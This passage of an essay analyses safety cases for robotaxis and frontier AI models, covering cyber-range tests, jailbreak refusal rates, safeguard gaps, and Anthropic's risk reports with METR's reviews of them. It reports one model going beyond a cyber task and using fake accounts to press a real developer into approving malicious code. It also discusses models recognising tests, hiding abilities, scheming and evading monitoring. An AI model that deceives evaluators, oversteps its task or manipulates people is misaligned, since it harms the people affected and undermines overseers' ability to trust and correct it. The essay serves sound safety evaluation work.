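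An end-to-end system removes the problem of parts that fail only in combination, but it makes repairs harder to justify. After the Cruise crash, engineers could identify the software that had misjudged the impact and change it. With a single model, they might have to retrain the whole system and show that it hadn't become worse at something else.

The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" for vehicle makers, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes as a way of regulating AI through a company's processes instead of technical requirements. It would cover data, model development, testing and monitoring, and authorities would not have to repeat their approval for each model update. This would save a great deal of work, but the safety case would need to show that the processes catch bad updates, as it would for changes approved in advance.

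The rules also need correcting. A British paper from the same meeting as Japan's found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessors, and that some instructions have no matching requirement. Another paper, which Britain wrote with its Vehicle Certification Agency, considers approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into. Several carmakers could then use one system without repeating the whole assessment, but suppliers might withhold information, and legal responsibility for a crash could become unclear.

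### Which conditions make the approach workable?

A limited task makes the list of hazards manageable. A robotaxi can do many things wrong, but it only drives, and its operator can keep it to certain streets and stop it in heavy snow. Restricting the area doesn't rule out surprises, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but it gives assessors a defined set of conditions to compare with the tests. The company can also learn one city's roads before applying to enter the next.

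Because crashes can be counted, later evidence can contradict a safety case's conclusion. Police, hospitals and insurers record crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants them to. Regulators also need the cars' mileage to interpret the number of crashes, and Consumer Reports wants companies to report it. Near misses could provide earlier warnings. A European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The data came from human drivers, so regulators still have to find out whether the same measure predicts crashes by driverless cars.

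Comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers gives regulators a way to define acceptable risk without inventing a number for an entirely new risk. There are decades of data on human drivers, and most robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled in a car driven by a person. Whether the standard should be the average driver or a careful one is still a political choice, and the comparison helps little with harms that human drivers rarely cause, such as dozens of cars blocking a junction at once.

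Fleet data then test the assumptions that no one could prove before release. The private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China had 8,000 cars in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. If all of them ran the same software and drove 100 miles a day, they would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than a year. No regulator could ask for that much driving before the first permit, so the early safety case has to rest on simulation, track tests, supervised driving and a small fleet. That makes it important that the authority can stop the fleet from growing when the evidence contradicts the company's argument.

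## Can a safety case support acceptable-risk claims for general-purpose models?

A safety case for a general-purpose model lacks the single task and the checkable crash record that help regulators of driverless cars. The model may write software for one customer and advise another on chemistry, and the worst harms people fear from it, such as an engineered epidemic, have no accident record.

The open-ended uses matter because a safety claim is supposed to cover a given use in a given environment. The provider of the call-grading tool could at least list accents and noise levels, but the developer of a chatbot can't list everything its customers will ask. Developers usually list harms instead of uses, as Measure 4.1 of the European code also does. They choose a few catastrophes and argue that no use of the model will cause them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recounts that Clymer and colleagues,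 who wrote one of the first proposals in 2024, counted only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. This keeps the argument to a manageable length, but it leaves out other harms a model could cause, such as flattering millions of vulnerable users into bad decisions.

The lack of past catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, because earlier models may have been unable to cause one, and new general-purpose models can often do things their predecessors couldn't. By contrast, the miles Waymo's cars have already driven are some evidence of how safe its next release will be, since an update rarely gives a car a completely new ability.

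### Inability, safeguards and trust

In 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues made the general argument for using safety cases. Most safety cases for general-purpose models use one or more of three arguments that Clymer and colleagues set out the same year. The developer can argue that the model could not cause a given harm, even if a user or the model itself tried. It can accept that the model could cause the harm but argue that safeguards would prevent it. Or it can argue that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause the harm even if it could.

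Inability is the simplest of these arguments to make because the developer doesn't have to know what the model would choose to do, but it stops working once models become capable enough. An argument from safeguards can still work at that point, but the developer then has to consider every way around the safeguards.

Trustworthiness is the hardest to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one attempt, for an AI agent trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The sketch has four main claims:

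1. Training has made the agent a skilled debater.
2. An agent that debates well under these rules is mostly honest.
3. Further training while people use the agent keeps its honesty from slipping much.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The argument depends most on the second claim, since a debater might also win by misleading the judge. The fourth claim limits the argument to uses that can tolerate occasional errors. An agent that gives a thousand small pieces of research advice can be wrong about a few of them, but "mostly honest" is not enough if a single lie could cause a disaster. The sketch also lists open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument became convincing.

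### The British template for cyberattacks

In November 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), a detailed inability argument. It shows how a developer could argue that a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks poses an acceptable risk. The template has four steps, illustrated here with an invented attack on a hospital.

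The developer first describes *risk models*, which are accounts of who might use the AI to harm whom, and how. In one, a criminal with little technical skill uses the AI to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. The developer then derives *proxy tasks*, which stand in for parts of the real attack, such as getting from one computer to another in a simulated network. Next, it decides how to test the AI on each task, including which tools and how many attempts the AI gets. Finally, it connects the results to the claim.

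The argument is that if the model could attack a real hospital, it could also do the proxy task, and since it can't do the proxy task, it can't attack the hospital. The first premise holds only if the proxy task is a necessary part of the real attack and no harder than it. The second holds only if testers brought out the model's full ability, since a model may fail just because nobody gave it a suitable tool. The argument also covers only the risk models on the developer's list, so it assumes that list is complete, as an argument from a hazard list does.

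A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. An attacker can keep trying, and even at a success rate of 5%, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The developer therefore needs to show that the model would fail across as many attempts as an attacker could make.

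*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to the template's claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template cites evidence for this claim without arguing how the evidence supports it. This omission is serious because tests of known attacks can't by themselves rule out new ones, so the argument would have to explain why those tests are still relevant. The later cyberattack case, which promised to detect any new kind of attack within a day, was one attempt to fill this gap.

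### How an inability argument expires

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on the hardest one, Zero Energy. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

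On 1 December 2026, AISI published its results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% in these conditions. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

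The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-run company.

But generous conditions are appropriate for testing an inability argument. The argument is that the model can't do the harm even without safeguards, so testers have to remove them. A failure in easy conditions is also stronger evidence of inability than a failure in hard ones. The head start is a more serious flaw, because a model that succeeded with it might have failed without it. AISI could repeat the test without the head start, but until it does, a developer can't cite Zero Energy as evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is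 unable to attack a hardened network.

Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on the model's failure to solve Zero Energy. That evidence would still apply to Sol, but reusing the argument for the next model would have led to a false conclusion. A developer could guard against this by listing "a model solves Zero Energy" among the conditions that would invalidate its justification. Measure 7.2 of the European code requires developers to list such conditions when they are foreseeable.

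Different tests of the same model can also support different conclusions. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved every challenge in network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% and 85% respectively. Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI's network was also hardened, though perhaps not to the same degree, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run. A developer with only Irregular's result could have made a plausible inability argument about hardened targets.

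OpenAI had already stopped short of making that argument. Its highest risk level for cyber abilities, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but announced before releasing Astra that it couldn't rule out "Critical". AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models.

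### From inability to safeguards

Once a model can cause the harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards or trust. In OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious with accounts it considered high-risk and gave its monitoring systems more context about those users.

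The improvement is large, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an 83% chance of getting at least one useful answer in 20 attempts. In practice, OpenAI might ban the account after the third attempt, or the attacker might need fifty useful answers in a row. A safety case would have to combine the refusal rate with facts like these.

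The developer also needs to know that its safeguards are switched on and cover what they should. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Testing the classifiers more often would have addressed the problem, provided the tests used the content the classifiers were supposed to catch rather than only the content they covered.

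### When a model recognises a test

A general-purpose model may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an oddly simple company network or a question that resembles a published benchmark. If it then hides an ability, the tests support a false inability argument, and if it behaves better than usual, they support a false claim that it is trustworthy.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model is scheming. A trustworthy model would pass every behaviour test, while a scheming model would recognise nine in ten tests and pass those. The reviewer would need 45 passes with no failures to bring her estimate below 1 in 1,000, assuming that whether the model recognises one test is independent of whether it recognises the others. If all the tests share a style that the model recognises, a scheming model passes all 45 and the reviewer learns almost nothing.

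AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 are evidence of how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

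AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it was training, a safety case can use the new results as evidence about ordinary use, but if the models recognised the test, they may still behave like Mythos 5 when they believe they are not being tested.

OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% in tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites this result as an implicit argument for risk reduction, but a developer would also have to show that the reduction carries over to real use.

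More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. The Mythos 5 runs affected real people partly because the model had access to the real internet. AISI sensibly no longer provides that access by default, although a closed network may be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Developers can compare test results with records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested, but ordinary use offers few opportunities to do anything catastrophic.

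### What the companies publish

Anthropic has come closest to publishing full safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions towards aims that people didn't intend. Anthropic issued larger risk reports in February and August 2026. The August report, which runs to 186 pages, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and raised the risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

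In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's checks on their behaviour. Later claims are that harm from known misalignment is low, that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably stop much of the remaining harm. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. This claim plays the same role as the assumption that a kettle's hazard list is complete, but Anthropic states it openly and argues for it.

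Much of the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities, because Anthropic treats the absence of detected misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely monitoring is to catch a misaligned model. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and monitoring finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.6% if monitoring would have caught 95% of such models, but only to about 8% if it would have caught 20%.

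Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the risk assessment. This review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it provides little independent evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

OpenAI publishes capability thresholds, test results and descriptions of its safeguards when it releases a model. Its overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring that includes the model's written reasoning, and an evaluation process that can block a model from use inside the company. These are useful parts of a safety case, but readers still have to work out how a given refusal rate or monitoring system makes the remaining risk acceptable.

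Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind also shared its argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme with external reviewers, who found it incomplete. That safety case addressed one kind of risk and relied on one main form of argument, so even a complete version would not have shown that the model was acceptably safe overall.

A company-wide report can cover models that a safety case for one product would miss, because companies use powerful models internally before they sell them, and some they never sell. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI risks, ran a risk assessment across companies in early 2026. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of a whole company much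 more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and has often accepted their main conclusions while rejecting part of the argument. METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

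If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The risk may well have been very low, but Anthropic's argument did not establish that.

METR's October review covered the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers' best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the July 2026 models was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training to make models behave well.

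They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters a great deal to an argument that relies on monitoring having found nothing.

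The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers couldn't search the company's records for problems the report left out. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor edits after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. These facts make the criticism more credible, but a regulator shouldn't depend on a company choosing not to use its veto.

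If the risk is acceptable mainly because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for their successors. The models in the report were already three months old when METR published its review. A developer that wants to keep releasing stronger models therefore has to improve the parts of the argument that METR found weakest.

A deeper review in November raised a similar concern about research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blog commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had *saturated*, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Saturated tests cannot show that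 a model is below a threshold.

METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgement, even though both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

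### Do these cases start too late?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan criticise safety cases for frontier AI from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They argue that researchers borrowed the name and the diagrams but left out much of the work that makes a safety case valuable. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system leaves service, whereas many of the AI versions begin when the developer is deciding whether to release a finished model.

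They compare AI development with that of aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. An AI developer should likewise explain decisions such as what it removed from the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or why it chose a design whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. It should examine these decisions while they are still easy to change.

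Feakins, Habli and Morgan also criticise Hilton and colleagues' proposal to write separate safety cases for stages such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments from a company's safety culture suit only less capable systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan think a more capable system may need a safe organisation around it even more, because it is harder for outsiders to understand and could do more damage. The Cruise collision supports this view.

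In one example safety case, the developer argues that a frontier model won't have a catastrophic impact by examining two hazardous events: deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer gives evidence from development, deployment and later use. This improves on a case that contains only final tests, but it covers very few hazardous events. The example is also meant to illustrate the method, not to justify releasing a real model.

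AI developers have good reason to rely heavily on final tests, because nobody can calculate how a change to the training data will affect a model's behaviour in every later conversation. Developers have to train the model and observe what it does. Evidence from design is therefore weaker for AI than for engines, where a designer can calculate how a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike. It is still worth having, because a model that recognises tests can't use that ability to change the record of how developers trained it.

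The criticism applies less to Anthropic's August report than to the 2024 proposals. Two of the report's subclaims concern training processes, and the company describes its review of models before internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary, lists disclosures including training directly on misaligned behaviour, by mistake or otherwise, during a production run, and agents having unmonitored access to sensitive resources. A safety case that started at public release could have omitted both.

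Traditional safety engineering also leaves some questions about acceptable risk unanswered. Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk. They suggest addressing this with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, but an infinite harm would justify any safeguard, including never releasing the model. Somebody would first have to decide what probability of such a catastrophe is tolerable.

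### Do safety cases harm reasoning?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write them and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern resembles Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, and the Nimrod safety case shows that it can be justified.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a good safety case is for. They say Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to confirm a decision it has already made. Writing out an argument can also improve reasoning, because researchers have to state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague. For example, Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities gave METR a specific claim to examine. These replies show that safety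 cases can help, but not that a company under pressure to release a model will write a good one.

Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for outsiders to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR therefore thinks, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that third parties should spend less effort checking structured safety cases and more on generating evidence. An investigator might form a hypothesis about how a model could evade monitoring, test it in several ways and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the same safeguards, and independent scientists could judge how well the investigation was done.

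Cotra's proposal would probably teach researchers more than another review of a company's written argument. But a regulator facing a release next month still needs some argument to decide whether the evidence is enough. The proposal and a safety case are compatible if the argument follows from the evidence and the company is willing to conclude that the model isn't safe enough.

A more basic objection comes from *agent foundations*, the search for a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Without such a theory, nobody knows what goals training has given a model, or whether good behaviour will continue when the model becomes more capable and has new opportunities. A safety case can organise test results without justifying the inference from past to future behaviour. Anthropic relies on such an inference when it argues partly from experience with its earlier models, though it acknowledges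 that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Engineers have often made useful safety claims before they had a complete theory. People ran steam boilers long before they understood thermodynamics, and they learned a great deal about safety when boilers exploded. Developers can learn from small AI failures in the same way, but they can't plan to learn from a catastrophe. They can also limit a safety claim to one model, with restricted access, for a few months, which requires much less extrapolation than a claim about all future models.
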